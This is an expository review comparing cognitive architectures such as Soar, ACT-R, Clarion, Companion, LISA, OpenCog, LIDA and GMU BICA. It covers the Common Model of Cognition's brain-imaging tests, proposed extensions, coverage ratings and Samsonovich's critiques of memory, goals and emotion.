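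The Common Model again outperformed each rival, with odds of more than 10²⁵⁰ to 1 in its favour if everyone has the same architecture. Odds that large require an average advantage of only about 31 to 1 for each of the 168 people. When architectures were allowed to differ between people, the Common Model had a 96.4% probability of being the most common. Connection strengths at rest correlated with those during tasks at 0.83, almost the same as the average correlation between different tasks (0.84).

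*Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research yields a foundational understanding*, an article for general readers by Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird, says that the Common Model gives more accurate results than leading models from neuroscience. This is too generous, because the rival models were neuroscientists' ideas simplified to five brain regions. One rival was also very similar to the Common Model, which is roughly a hub around the prefrontal cortex with an added link between perception and action, so the comparison between those two depended mostly on that link.

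Sibert and colleagues acknowledge that their perception region covered only vision, that large parts of the brain were missing, and that an untested architecture might do better. Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, partly addressed the last concern by inferring the connections from the task data without first specifying an architecture. The resulting network shared many connections with the Common Model. But they still looked for connections between regions that matched the Common Model's five parts, so they did not test whether those are the right parts.

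None of this shows how the brain represents knowledge, because the scans would support the same connections whether the regions exchanged symbols or distributed patterns. The test also can't favour ACT-R, Soar or Sigma over the other two, because all three share the structure it supports.

### Proposed extensions

The 2017 model left out reflection because its authors could not reach a consensus on it, as Jackson, in *Toward Human-Level Models of Minds*, reports. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, now want to add metacognition without adding a module for it. In their view, a system reflects on itself whenever its working memory contains information about its own processing. They propose three sources of such information:

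- Each module reports its state in working memory, for instance that a retrieval has failed or that a result is doubtful.
- A separate episodic memory lets the system recall how it reasoned earlier.
- Working memory can hold imagined situations, marked so that the system does not mistake them for the real one.

They illustrate this with Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word. A player thinks of "tripe" and knows from semantic memory that the word is uncommon. The player then searches episodic memory, which retrieves no particular occasion but gives a strong sense that the word is familiar. An uncommon word that feels familiar was probably the answer to an earlier puzzle, so the player discards it.

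None of the three architectures has all of this. Soar has substates for imagined situations and a separate episodic memory, but no general assessment of how desirable a situation is. Sigma has substates and that assessment, but only one declarative memory. ACT-R has neither substates nor a separate episodic memory, and its modellers mark imagined situations by reserving particular slots for them.

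Emotion has proved harder to include. Rosenbloom and colleagues propose two new modules. The first would detect signals such as surprise and familiarity in the workings of the other modules. The second would combine these signals with information from the body and the senses into an emotional state, which would then affect perception, memory and the choice of actions. The proposal grew out of a workshop in June 2022, but the researchers wrote to the participants twice without reaching a consensus among them. They are also unsure whether surprise and familiarity are detected by a separate module or throughout the system. If emotion does need new modules, the original five parts are not enough for a humanlike mind.

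### One sentence in six designs

In the Common Model, memories hold symbols with numbers attached, which allows many ways of representing the same information. The table shows one plausible way for each of the six main designs to represent the sentence "Mary gave John a book", though modellers could choose others.

| Design | Form of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Soar | Separate elements with a shared identifier: G1 action give; G1 giver Mary; G1 recipient John; G1 object book |
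| ACT-R | One chunk in one buffer, with slots for action, giver, recipient and object |
| Clarion | A node at the explicit level, connected to nodes for features such as "giver: Mary" at the implicit level |
| Companion | A logical statement: gave(Mary, John, book) |
| LISA | A unit for the whole statement, and three role bindings that fire in turn |
| OpenCog | A link that joins "gave", Mary, John and the book, with a probability and an importance |

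The Soar and ACT-R versions contain the same information. Laird points out that both are graphs made of the same small pieces, each with a node, a label and a value. But a Soar rule can match pieces anywhere in working memory, whereas an ACT-R rule can only match chunks in a buffer.

To turn "John gave Mary a book" into "Mary gave John a book", Soar, ACT-R, Companion and OpenCog only need to exchange the two names. LISA also uses the same units for Mary in both sentences, but it has to keep three groups of units firing at separate times. The swap is harder in the Clarion version because its network would treat "giver: Mary" and "recipient: Mary" as different features, so what it learns about Mary as a giver would not automatically apply to her as a recipient.

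To answer the question "Who gave John the book?", ACT-R and Soar can search declarative memory with a description that leaves out the giver. ACT-R answers more slowly if John appears in many other facts, which is known as the fan effect. OpenCog can search its graph for the same pattern with the giver left blank. LISA can retrieve the sentence by its features, but sentences about similar people doing something else may interfere.

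The designs differ in how they recognize that two events are similar. Suppose the next sentence is "Sue lent Tom a pen". LISA can match it to the earlier sentence about giving because lending and giving share features, and Clarion's implicit level can detect the overlap in the same way. Companion has to redescribe both events as transfers, since "lent" and "gave" are different relations. In Soar or ACT-R, a rule about giving would not fire. OpenCog needs a stored or inferred link between giving and lending before it can treat them alike.

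If Mary gives John a book, Companion can retrieve a story in which someone received a present and thanked the giver, and infer that John will thank Mary. OpenCog can infer this too and give it a probability, but it needs reliable background figures to calculate that probability. In Soar, a rule can immediately add "John has the book". But if the programmer writes this as a conclusion drawn directly from the record of Mary's gift, Soar will keep the conclusion for as long as it keeps the record, even after John gives the book away. An operator has to change the owner instead.

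If John then gives the book to Sue, and Sue gives it to Tom, Soar can keep all three events in working memory. ACT-R may have to store the earlier events in declarative memory and retrieve them later, and each retrieval can fail. LISA can hold only four to six bindings at once and needs three for each event, so it can hold at most two of the events together.

### What each design commits itself to

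These differences come from a few basic choices:

| Design | Form of knowledge | Long-term memory | Limit on working memory | Can the system use its own numbers? | Main source of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soar | Symbols with numbers | Rules, facts and episodes stored separately | None fixed | Only indirectly | Programmers, teachers and learned rules |
| ACT-R | Symbols with numbers | Rules and one declarative memory | One chunk per buffer | Only indirectly | Modellers, then practice |
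| Clarion | Rules above neural networks | Separate for action and other knowledge, at two levels | Not a central claim | Yes, for regulation | Trial and error, or instruction |
| Companion | Logical descriptions | Cases, generalizations and general knowledge | No tight limit on matching | Yes, the scores of its matches | A large knowledge base, then examples |
| LISA | Structural units and distributed features | Stored statements | Four to six role bindings | No mechanism for it | Modellers (DORA learns relations) |
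| OpenCog | A graph with numbers | One shared graph | A threshold of importance | Yes | Programmers, data and inference |

### Symbols or distributed patterns

Symbols handle swapping Mary and John better, while patterns are better for matching "lent" with "gave", which may be why most architectures now combine the two. The Common Model does not explain how to combine them. *Bridging Generative Networks with the Common Model of Cognition* (2024) points out that the Common Model has no way to interpret what happens inside a neural network at the level of thoughts and goals.

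LISA and Companion lead to different predictions about how people match stories, which an experiment could test. Participants would match a story about giving with stories about handing over, lending, selling and stealing. If people match relations by shared features, as LISA does, the matches should become gradually harder as the meanings move apart. If people need identical relations, as Companion does, difficulty should jump at the point where they have to redescribe the events. Companion's developers could explain a gradual increase by assuming that some redescriptions take longer than others, so they would have to specify those times before the experiment.

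### One memory or several

Soar stores facts and experiences separately, while ACT-R puts both in one declarative memory. Laird considers this the least fundamental difference between the two designs, but it affects how they record events. Soar records each situation automatically. An ACT-R model has to encode the time of an event deliberately, which takes reasoning steps and still does not capture everything that was in its buffers at that moment.

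Laird and colleagues describe a task that needs such a record. A one-armed robot puts leftovers in a refrigerator and closes the door after each item. An instructor tells it to do better. The robot replays the episode, notices that it keeps closing the door and immediately opening it again, and learns to leave the door open while there is more to store. A system without episodic memory could learn the same lesson only if it had happened to store the right facts beforehand.

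Lebiere, one of ACT-R's developers, and others now propose a separate episodic memory for the Common Model, so the two camps have moved closer. Brain data could help to decide whether people also have a separate episodic memory. Sibert and colleagues suggest that their method could divide long-term memory into semantic and episodic regions. If the divided model explained the brain scans no better than the original after the penalty for complexity, the remaining argument for separate memories would be that they are useful.

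OpenCog stores procedures and facts in a single graph, so it lacks the boundary between them that protects stored facts in Soar and ACT-R. Researchers could compare the two approaches by introducing the same faulty procedure into both kinds of system and counting how many facts it damages.

### Limited or unlimited working memory

Laird thinks the organization of working memory may be the most fundamental difference between ACT-R and Soar. Soar's working memory has no fixed limit, which makes complex agents easier to build but less likely to show human limitations. Soar can delete elements whose activation has fallen below a threshold, but its users rarely turn this on.

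The choice partly reflects what each group wanted to achieve first. In *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, Rosenbloom says that Soar's developers have accepted a somewhat less accurate model of people in return for a wider range of abilities. He compares this to roughly planning a whole journey before working out the details. ACT-R's developers put accuracy first. Rosenbloom says neither approach has been very good at producing a single system that is accurate across a broad range of tasks.

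The evidence for a limit on human working memory is strong, and includes the effects of age and brain damage that LISA reproduces, but whether general intelligence benefits from such a limit is a separate question. To explore both, Laird suggests giving Soar a small working memory, plus perhaps one buffer to describe the current impasse, which would allow at least one level of reasoning about its own reasoning. If this version could still plan and learn from instruction, and made more humanlike mistakes, ACT-R's limits would look like a sound basis for a general agent. If it failed at long plans that people can manage, either the limit would be too tight or people would have ways around it that the model lacks.

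### Numbers behind a wall

Activation and utility strongly influence what ACT-R and Soar do, but the systems cannot read them. Laird describes a "wall" between the knowledge an agent reasons with and the numbers the architecture keeps about that knowledge. An agent can assess or change these numbers only indirectly, for example by inferring that a memory is weak from its slow retrieval or by rehearsing a fact to strengthen it.

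People seem to know more than this about their own memories. They can feel sure that they know a name they can't recall, and in that case they have no answer whose speed they could judge. Laird therefore considers letting agents read some of the numbers, such as the activation of a retrieved fact, to judge how far to trust it. He is more wary of letting them change the numbers, because this would interfere with the processes that calculate them. For example, an agent that could set its own utilities could make a useless action look valuable without ever having succeeded with it.

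The 2025 proposal for metacognition makes the same compromise. Modules would report signals such as confidence and familiarity, which the agent could read, but it could not control the calculations behind them. OpenCog is much more open, since its processes work directly with the probabilities and importance of Atoms.

Psychologists could test how much direct access people have to the state of their memories by asking them, after each failed recall, how likely they are to recognize the answer. If these judgments predicted recognition better than anything the participants could infer from the question or from how long they searched, people would have some direct access, and a model that blocks it completely would be wrong about the human mind. The test is simpler for an artificial agent. Researchers could build it with and without the extra signals about the state of its memory, and compare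 how often each version acts on a mistaken memory.

### Written or learned content

In the Common Model, learning is automatic. Rosenbloom and colleagues write that people do not decide what goes into long-term memory, because the architecture determines it from whatever they think about. ACT-R works this way, storing a chunk whenever a buffer clears. Soar, one of the three architectures behind the Common Model, follows it for episodes but not for facts, which an agent has to store deliberately.

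People still write much of these systems' knowledge by hand. Rosenbloom sees this as an advantage because such knowledge usually consists of general principles that people can read. He also takes it as a sign that the architectures' ability to learn is incomplete. A system without enough knowledge and skills is hard to evaluate as a whole across many kinds of task.

Jackson doubts that the Common Model's few kinds of learning are enough. The model's premise is that complex learning combines simple kinds, such as adjusting to rewards, merging procedures and storing facts. Jackson thinks human-level intelligence also requires inventing new ways to represent a problem and reasoning about how to improve one's own methods. Procedural memory in the Common Model has no direct access to itself, so a baker's procedure for making bread could not rewrite itself. Rosenbloom told Jackson that Soar and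 ACT-R may already be able to get round this by describing the procedure in working memory, reasoning about the description, and creating a new procedure from the result.

A fair test would fix each system's starting content, give it a long series of unfamiliar tasks with teaching but no new programming, and record how much help each task required. If later tasks needed steadily less help, the architecture would be turning experience into general ability, as its designers hope. Soar's Rosie has come closest to such a test, but it still depends on close guidance from a teacher.

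## How much of the human mind the designs cover

An architecture's *coverage* is the range of human mental functions it supports. Two architectures may represent facts equally well but differ in coverage because only one can see, hold a conversation or judge its own reasoning. Measuring coverage requires a list of functions, and several researchers have written such lists.

### Lists of what a mind must do

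Newell published the best-known list of criteria for a theory of the mind in 1980 and revised it in 1990. He wanted theories to explain how people function, as well as fit laboratory results. He complained that theories of short-term memory set limits without showing that a person with those limits could act intelligently. A theory that predicts the results of memory experiments exactly is still wrong if it implies that nobody can follow a story.

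In 2003, ACT-R's developers, Anderson and Lebiere, condensed Newell's two lists into 12 criteria, which they called the Newell Test. They suggested a measure for each criterion and graded two theories on a scale from "best" to "worst". The theories were ACT-R and *classical connectionism*, a family of fairly simple neural networks that psychologists have used as models of the mind since the 1980s.

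| Criterion | Suggested measure | ACT-R | Classical connectionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Could it carry out any computation, apart from slips? | Better | Mixed |
| Real-time operation | Can it respond as fast as people do? | Best | Worse |
| Adaptive behaviour | Does its behaviour serve a purpose in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | How does its performance change as its knowledge grows? | Mixed | Worse |
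| Dynamic behaviour | Can it cope with a changing environment? | Better | Mixed |
| Combining knowledge | Can it make everyday inferences and analogies? | Mixed | Worse |
| Natural language | Could it take a language test? | Worse | Better |
| Consciousness | Can it explain what conscious processes are for? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Can it learn in all the ways people do? | Better | Better |
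| Development | Can it account for how children's abilities develop? | Worse | Better |
| Evolution | Does it relate to evolution and to other animals? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its parts correspond to the brain's? | Worse | Best |

Both theories received one "best", four "betters", two "mixed", four "worses" and one "worst", so the grades show where each theory is strong or weak, but not which is better overall. Anderson and Lebiere admitted that some of their measures were better than others. They suggested reading a passage and answering questions about it as a measure for language, but found no good measure for evolution. They had tended to think that consciousness has no function, and ACT-R did not address it directly, but they kept it as a criterion because Newell had asked theorists to consider every one.

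The Newell Test gives a theory credit for each area it addresses. Taatgen (2004), in *Poppering the Newell Test*, objects that it puts too little weight on ruling out false predictions. A theory with a loose account of all 12 areas could score higher than one with a precise account of six. Taatgen would keep Newell's list but use it for a stricter test of whether a theory's predictions could turn out to be false. Roberts and Pashler had made a similar demand of models that fit human data.

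Ron Sun's list, in *Desiderata for cognitive architectures* (2004), puts more weight on realism. An architecture should suit the environments people live in, resemble human thought, and be something that evolution could have produced. It should also be adaptable and modular, handle routine activity, and benefit from the interaction of its parts. Such lists include what their writers already think important, and this last requirement also describes Sun's own design, Clarion, where explicit and implicit knowledge train each other.

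Another list came out of a workshop on artificial general intelligence in Knoxville, Tennessee, in October 2009. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, name 14 areas of ability:

- perception, attention, memory and learning
- reasoning, planning and quantitative skills
- physical action and building or creating things
- communication and social interaction
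- motivation, emotion, and understanding oneself and others

Each area on the list has subdivisions. Motivation, for instance, includes putting off a reward and acting for the benefit of others. The list is described as intuitive, and its details are not presented as definitive. It is meant to stop researchers from picking a test environment and then setting only the tasks that suit it. The areas are deliberately unordered, because some projects begin with perception and movement and others with language and inference.

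Adams and colleagues would test these abilities through tasks that need many of them at once. In one proposal, a system works through a school reading curriculum. It starts with picture books, where it has to match the characters in the text to those in the pictures, and eventually has to judge an author's purpose and whether a text is fair. A system with a separate program for each area could pass only if those programs worked together.

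### Samsonovich's catalogue

Alexei Samsonovich, who works on an architecture called GMU BICA, compared existing designs using their developers' own descriptions, collected in an online table. Samsonovich reviewed the version of 20 September 2010, which covered 26 architectures but not Companion or LISA. Lebiere and Andrea Stocco described ACT-R, Laird described Soar, Sun described Clarion, and Goertzel described CogPrime, the design behind OpenCog.

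Every entry began with a short overview and a diagram of the main parts. Each then listed features such as types of memory, attention and consciousness, followed by learning and development, applications, scalability and limitations. Kotseruba and Tsotsos credit the catalogue with bringing together separate research communities and helping to match up their terms.

In 2011, a short follow-up compared the designs feature by feature. It looked for features that many designs shared, that only one had, or that were missing, to try to identify what the field needed for a major advance. It also considered how much a system must start with before it can learn the rest.

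### How self-description inflates coverage

A catalogue based on developers' descriptions of their own designs tends to overstate coverage, even if every developer is honest. An entry for "attention" may refer to something the developers plan to build, a program they have written or a model they have tested. The same word can also describe very different abilities in different designs.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos looked for three kinds of visual attention mechanism, which select some visual information, restrict what the system looks at, or suppress distractions. Many architectures had mechanisms of the first two kinds, but often as a side effect of other decisions. For example, the limited field of view of a robot's camera counts as a way of restricting vision. So do task instructions, which every architecture with vision uses. Only three architectures suppressed information that was irrelevant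 to the task by processing the image itself or by using a cue's position, and a fourth ignored regions that its robot could not reach.

Outside reviewers can only partly correct for this. Publications often leave out whether an ability belongs to the architecture or to an addition made for one application, so Kotseruba and Tsotsos counted both. Nine architectures, including CogPrime, had some form of vision, but their publications described it in too little detail to analyse.

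A comparison of theories on paper can favour the one with less working software. Huuhtanen (2019), in *Standard model of the mind and perceptual control theory*, checked two general theories, the Common Model of Cognition and perceptual control theory, against ten functions, including perception, memory, imagination and consciousness. The Common Model summarizes three running architectures. Perceptual control theory, the older of the two, explains all behaviour as an attempt to keep perceptions close to a goal, much as a thermostat keeps a room close to a set temperature. Huuhtanen found perceptual control theory more comprehensive, but added that only practical tests could show how useful either theory would be for building a humanlike system.

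### What 84 architectures could do by 2017

The survey by Kotseruba and Tsotsos is a better guide to what researchers had built, because it included only architectures with working software and covered what people had done with them. They found more than 900 projects that used the 84 architectures. Over a third of these projects reproduced psychological experiments, and nearly a quarter involved robots. The results describe the field around 2017, before language models changed what software could do with text.

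Nineteen of the architectures did not learn. For some, this was deliberate. For example, engineers use a model of an air traffic controller to predict how a trained person will perform with new equipment, and a model that kept learning might be less useful for this. Others were new, and their developers might add learning later.

According to the survey, almost half the architectures had no vision. Its lists suggest a slightly lower figure of 40%, made up of 25 architectures with no vision and nine described in too little detail. Most of those that processed images could recognize only a few kinds of object. Only Leabra, an architecture modelled on the brain, could tell dozens of kinds apart.

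About a third of the architectures had some metacognition, such as keeping a record of their reasoning to find mistakes, but researchers had shown its benefits only in narrow areas. Very few of the architectures could work out what another person believed.

Only seven architectures supported creativity, though the count depends heavily on the definition. The seven include a neural model that solves word-association puzzles, although Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that the research was mainly about how the brain might represent words. Soar has solved the same kind of puzzle but is not among the seven. Adams and colleagues count forming new concepts as part of creation, which would add Companion and LISA because both form general descriptions from examples.

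No architecture came close to supporting all the functions in the survey, even in theory. The survey covered only a small part of the mind. Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that a well-known review lists nearly 3,000 human cognitive abilities.

Architectures are also difficult to compare through their results, because different groups rarely modelled the same experiment. The main exception was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of discs between rods. Soar, ACT-R and Clarion all have models of this puzzle or a variant of it, but the groups did not compare their models with the same human data.

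### LIDA: attention and a claim about consciousness

LIDA, an architecture by Stan Franklin and his colleagues, falls under two headings because of one mechanism. Its predecessor, a program called IDA, found new postings for US Navy sailors at the end of a tour of duty. IDA's developers wrote its knowledge by hand, and LIDA was meant to add learning. *LIDA* (Franklin, Madl and colleagues, 2013) describes a design based mainly on *global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed to explain what consciousness does.

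According to global workspace theory, many specialized processes run in the brain at once, most of them unconsciously. They form temporary groups, called coalitions, that compete for attention. The winning coalition's information goes out to all the other processes, so they can work on the same thing.

Suppose a LIDA agent is controlling a kitchen robot that is chopping carrots when a smoke alarm goes off:

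1. **Understanding.** The agent interprets what it senses with the help of its memories. It recognizes the carrots, the knife and the alarm.
2. **Competition.** One coalition contains information about the carrots and another about the alarm. The alarm is more urgent, so its coalition wins.
3. **Broadcast.** The information about the alarm becomes available throughout the system.
4. **Action and learning.** The broadcast brings up possible responses, such as turning off the stove, and the agent selects one. Several memories can learn from the same broadcast at the same time.

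Complex thought takes many such cycles. Franklin and colleagues suggest that each one takes people about 200 to 300 milliseconds. Cycles can overlap, so there may be five to ten per second, but the broadcasts happen one after another.

LIDA's attention is more general than a mechanism for moving a camera or choosing part of an image because, in theory, what wins the competition for attention can be something the agent sees, remembers or imagines. The developers also tested the mechanism against human data. One LIDA model reproduces the *attentional blink*, people's tendency to miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession.

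LIDA has *functional consciousness*, meaning that some information becomes available to the whole system and affects its actions and learning. Franklin and colleagues take no position on whether an artificial agent, or even an animal, has subjective experience. Baars's theory goes further and proposes that people consciously experience the contents of the winning coalition. Reproducing the attentional blink supports LIDA as a model of attention, but it cannot settle whether those contents are consciously experienced, because a system without any experience could also miss the second target.

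Franklin and colleagues are unusually careful to separate theory from software, using different labels for LIDA's conceptual model and the parts they have programmed. "Learning is mostly conceptual as of yet," they write, although learning was the reason for building LIDA. They had designed and partly programmed its use of emotions as motives, but had not tested it systematically. They also warn that even the programmed parts are very simple versions of the psychological processes they are named after. LIDA would get the same mark for attention, learning and emotion in a table that recorded only whether a design had each one.

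### The six main designs compared

A useful comparison therefore has to separate plans from working software, and working software from results. The table below uses four ratings:

- **Absent:** neither the developers' papers nor the survey of 84 architectures describes a mechanism or model for the function.
- **Claimed:** the developers explain how the function would work but do not describe a running version.
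- **Implemented:** running software has at least a simple form of the function, but no reported result tests it directly.
- **Demonstrated:** a running model has performed a task that depends on the function or reproduced human results about it.

Each cell shows the highest rating that any model of the design has received. LISA is not among the 84 architectures, so its ratings come from its developers' papers. Companion's ratings also come mainly from its developers' papers. A rating could be too low if these sources omit a published model.

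| Function | Soar | ACT-R | Clarion | Companion | LISA | OpenCog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Implemented | Demonstrated | Implemented | Demonstrated | Absent | Implemented |
| Attention | Implemented | Demonstrated | Implemented | Implemented | Implemented | Implemented |
| Procedural memory | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Absent | Implemented |
| Memory for facts | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Implemented |
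| Episodic memory | Demonstrated | Absent | Implemented | Demonstrated | Absent | Claimed |
| Learning | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |
| Reasoning | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Implemented |
| Language | Demonstrated | Implemented | Claimed | Demonstrated | Absent | Implemented |
| Emotion and motivation | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Absent | Implemented |
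| Metacognition | Demonstrated | Claimed | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Absent | Claimed |
| Social understanding | Implemented | Demonstrated | Absent | Claimed | Absent | Claimed |
| Creativity | Absent | Absent | Demonstrated | Absent | Absent | Claimed |

All six designs also have some form of working memory. "Social understanding" here means working out what others know, want or will do, and "creativity" means producing something both new and suitable. Episodic memory is listed as "absent" for ACT-R because ACT-R has no separate store for experiences.

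How the designs rank depends on which ratings count. OpenCog would come first in a simple checklist because it is the only design with no "absent" ratings. But it has only one "demonstrated" rating, for learning, based on a program that sorted documents by their authors and citations. Goertzel helped write the list of 14 abilities, so it is not surprising that his design has a place for most human functions. The developers of LISA set out to explain only relational reasoning. LISA would come last in the checklist, with four functions, but it has three "demonstrated" ratings.

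Differences of one or two cells between the other four designs mean very little. Kotseruba and Tsotsos discourage readers from ranking architectures by their charts, because a mark shows that an ability exists but not how far it extends. The ratings here have the same limit. Companion's rating for perception is based on interpreting drawings and ACT-R's mostly on work with simulated screens, and both fall far short of human vision.

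The evidence in the emotion row is even more varied. Clarion has drives that lead to goals, and researchers have used it to model how people cope with bullying and how social anxiety affects them. Soar's emotional appraisals exist only in an experimental version. Companion can recognize that a problem looks daunting because it resembles an earlier failure. ACT-R has a model of one effect of emotion, that of arousal on memory, but the model does not give ACT-R any motives of its own.

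Some of the "implemented" ratings are generous. Soar, Clarion and Companion receive one for attention mainly because their tasks limit what they look at, and LISA because it partly chooses which statement to consider next. Soar's rating for social understanding is based on its ability to search an opponent's possible moves in a game, which does not require understanding what the opponent believes.

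ACT-R has better evidence for social understanding. Researchers have used it to model false-belief tasks, which test whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken. In a related experiment, a robot running an ACT-R model was patrolling a building with a person when their instructions changed from the south area to the west. When the person set off south anyway, the robot inferred that she might have forgotten the change and reminded her. Clarion has social drives and models of social situations, but these represent the agent's own motives and reactions, so they do not count as understanding other people's.

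The strongest evidence for metacognition comes from Clarion and Companion. Clarion reproduced the results of two experiments on how people monitor their own knowledge, and Companion reproduced findings on how people combine incomplete knowledge into explanations. Soar is rated for using substates to decide how to continue when stuck. ACT-R is rated only "claimed" because it lacks several of the parts it would need to reflect on its own processes in the way Lebiere and others have proposed for the Common Model.

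For language, a Soar model handles commands and questions in English and Spanish, and Companion has answered school examination questions from simplified texts. Clarion is rated "claimed" because Sun has proposed adding language models, which would also affect several other rows. Ability tests for language models are a separate matter, since they may not show which part of a combined system produced the result.

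### Abilities spread over separate models

None of the columns describes a single running system. For instance, ACT-R's models of sentence recognition, driving and patrolling are separate programs. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that most of the 84 architectures needed a new model, parameters or knowledge base for each new task, and did not carry knowledge over from one task to the next. Huuhtanen concludes that most architectures look more like collections of small theories than the unified theories Newell wanted.

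Kotseruba and Tsotsos name one exception, the Semantic Pointer Architecture, which is built from simulated neurons and can perform eight unrelated tasks without anyone resetting it or changing its parameters in between. A person does far more kinds of things in a day, but one system that performs all eight tasks is better evidence of general ability than eight separate programs would be.

Laird and Robert Wray listed 12 requirements for a general architecture and warned that a design that meets some of them may not be extendable to the others, because the changes could stop it from meeting the first ones. For example, a large episodic memory could make an agent too slow to react, and emotional signals could disrupt the way it chooses actions. Adams and colleagues quote this warning against the common assumption that researchers can combine separate abilities later.

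Rating one agent at a time would avoid this problem. Among Soar's agents, Rosie would rate well because it combines language, learning from instruction and action in a real environment. But Soar would keep its rating for emotion only if someone added the experimental appraisals to Rosie and showed that it could still learn its games.

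## The limits that Samsonovich and other critics identify

Samsonovich (2013), in *Extending Cognitive Architectures*, objects that the memories, goals and emotions developers had recently added to the established designs can work and still be much weaker than the human abilities they are named after. Most of his examples come from Soar.

### Memories that do not change

Human memories change when people recall them. If a woman remembers a colleague snapping at her in a meeting and later learns that he had just had bad news, she may remember him as upset rather than rude the next time she recalls the meeting. People also remember things they have only imagined, such as a plan for next summer, and they can use one memory to find another, for example by working out which meeting it was and who else was there.

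Samsonovich points out that Soar stores episodes as snapshots that do not change once stored, and that nearly all of them show real situations. Soar may also merge similar episodes, which blurs the line between remembering an event and knowing a general fact. Soar has few of the links between episodes that step-by-step recall requires. As a first improvement, Samsonovich suggests storing the agent's goal as an imagined experience. The agent could then examine the goal as it would a memory and revise its understanding of what it wants.

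Later work has supplied little of this. The snapshots in Soar's episodic memory leave out substates, so Soar has no record of what it has imagined. None of the architectures behind the Common Model yet has everything in the 2025 proposal for metacognition.

An artificial mind may not need memories that change. Samsonovich argues that reinterpreting the past after correcting a belief makes an agent's thinking more consistent. But an agent could get the same benefit, without the false memories that people acquire, by keeping the original memory and storing the new interpretation beside it. His case for remembering imagined futures is stronger, because an agent that returns to an unfinished plan needs to know what it hoped to achieve as well as which steps remain.

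### Goals that serve a fixed higher goal

By 2013 some programs could choose their own goals, including one that Samsonovich cites from a simulated naval game. He objects that a permanent higher goal still guides these choices, so the programs are choosing only subgoals. A person can also give up the higher goal. For example, a medical student who has always wanted to be a surgeon may discover that she prefers research and change what she counts as success.

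Of the six main designs, Clarion comes closest to this, because its goals come from many competing drives instead of a single task. Its designers chose the drives, but people don't choose theirs either, and Samsonovich's own proposal also starts from a few innate drives. Any agent needs some standard for preferring one goal to another, and the important question is how far experience can change that standard. In a convincing test, an agent would adopt a goal that its designers had not listed and keep it even when it did not serve the goals they had supplied.

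### Other minds and mixed feelings

AI programs usually represent another person's beliefs as statements among their own, such as "Ana believes that the shop is open". Samsonovich contrasts this with imagining Ana's situation from her point of view. Someone who does this can use the thoughts and feelings they would have in her place to predict that she will set off now, find the door locked and be annoyed. Psychologists disagree about how much people rely on this kind of simulation and how much on general knowledge of how minds work.

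ACT-R's models of false beliefs and the patrol robot that guessed its partner had forgotten an instruction show that programs can reason usefully about what others believe. But to meet Samsonovich's standard, an agent would have to apply all its ordinary reasoning from the other person's position, including in situations nobody had prepared it for.

He criticizes Soar's treatment of emotion because its appraisal module sums up the agent's whole situation in one signal, which then serves as a reward. Someone who beats a friend at chess may be pleased to win, sorry for the friend and worried that the friend resents it. These feelings require several appraisals at once, including one of the friend's feelings, and Soar's module cannot represent them.

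Soar still has that limit. The 2024 proposal for emotion modules in the Common Model would go further, but other groups now add emotions to language agents instead. *Feeling First, Speaking Second* (Buscaroli and Tamburini, 2026) separates an agent's emotional reaction from its decision about what to say. *Emotional Cognitive Modeling Framework with Desire-Driven Objective Optimization for LLM-empowered Agent* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives simulated people emotional states, and desires that shape their goals.

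### Learner critical mass

Samsonovich applies the idea of critical mass to learning. In nuclear physics, critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. *Learner critical mass* is the smallest architecture, with the least initial knowledge and skill, that could learn as people do and reach the level a typical person reaches in similar conditions. Teachers, examples and books may help it learn. He expects this architecture to be fairly simple, so that nobody has to build every human ability by hand.

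A 2008 symposium preface by Samsonovich and Mueller, *Toward a Growing Computational Replica of the Human Mind*, contains an early version of the idea. They add that researchers would need a "ladder", a sequence of goals for the learner to climb. They would measure success by the effort needed to add each new ability, which should fall as the system takes over more of its own education. This is a better measure than a checklist because it doesn't depend on what designers call their modules. However, nobody has established how large the critical mass is. *Why BICA is Necessary for AGI* (Samsonovich, 2009) treats this as something to discover by experiment.

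He argues that the need for emotion follows from what a learner needs to go beyond its lessons. Such a learner has to set its own goals. To choose among possible goals it needs values, and these have to develop as it learns. In people, he argues, values are bound up with social emotions such as pride, shame and trust.

Samsonovich also sketches how a machine might do this. It would combine basic concepts that all languages share, such as "have", "see" and "more", into possible goals such as "possess", "explore" and "dominate", then use a hierarchy of values to select among them. Getting the values right matters a great deal, since the possible goals include dominating others. New values would come from *moral schemas*, which recognize patterns of feelings between people, such as resentment or compassion. Samsonovich regards these schemas as the key part of the critical mass, and leaves open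 whether they are innate or learned.

According to *Cognitively Inspired Components for Social Conversational Agents* (2023), Samsonovich in 2020 listed the field's key challenges as human-level emotional intelligence, understanding of context, and active learning driven by the agent's own values.

### GMU BICA and its proposed tests

Samsonovich had already tried to build some of what he found missing. He designed GMU BICA, a "biologically inspired cognitive architecture" from George Mason University, with Kenneth De Jong and Giorgio Ascoli. Their final report, *An Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture* (Air Force Research Laboratory, 2008), describes a working memory made up of separate *mental states*. Each has a label for whose thoughts it contains and when, such as "I-Now", "I-Goal" or "Boss-Now". Episodic memory stores mental states that are no longer active. The architecture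 therefore represents imagined goals and other people's perspectives in the same form as the agent's own experiences.

In the report's main example, the agent has been driving its boss around a virtual city. The boss gets out and says the agent may go home but should fill the tank, and that he will take a train. The agent creates one mental state for what the boss is thinking and another for what he wants. From the boss's point of view, the next problem is getting to the station. The agent imagines driving him there and offers him a lift, although he hasn't asked for one. He says he would rather walk, and the agent drops the idea.

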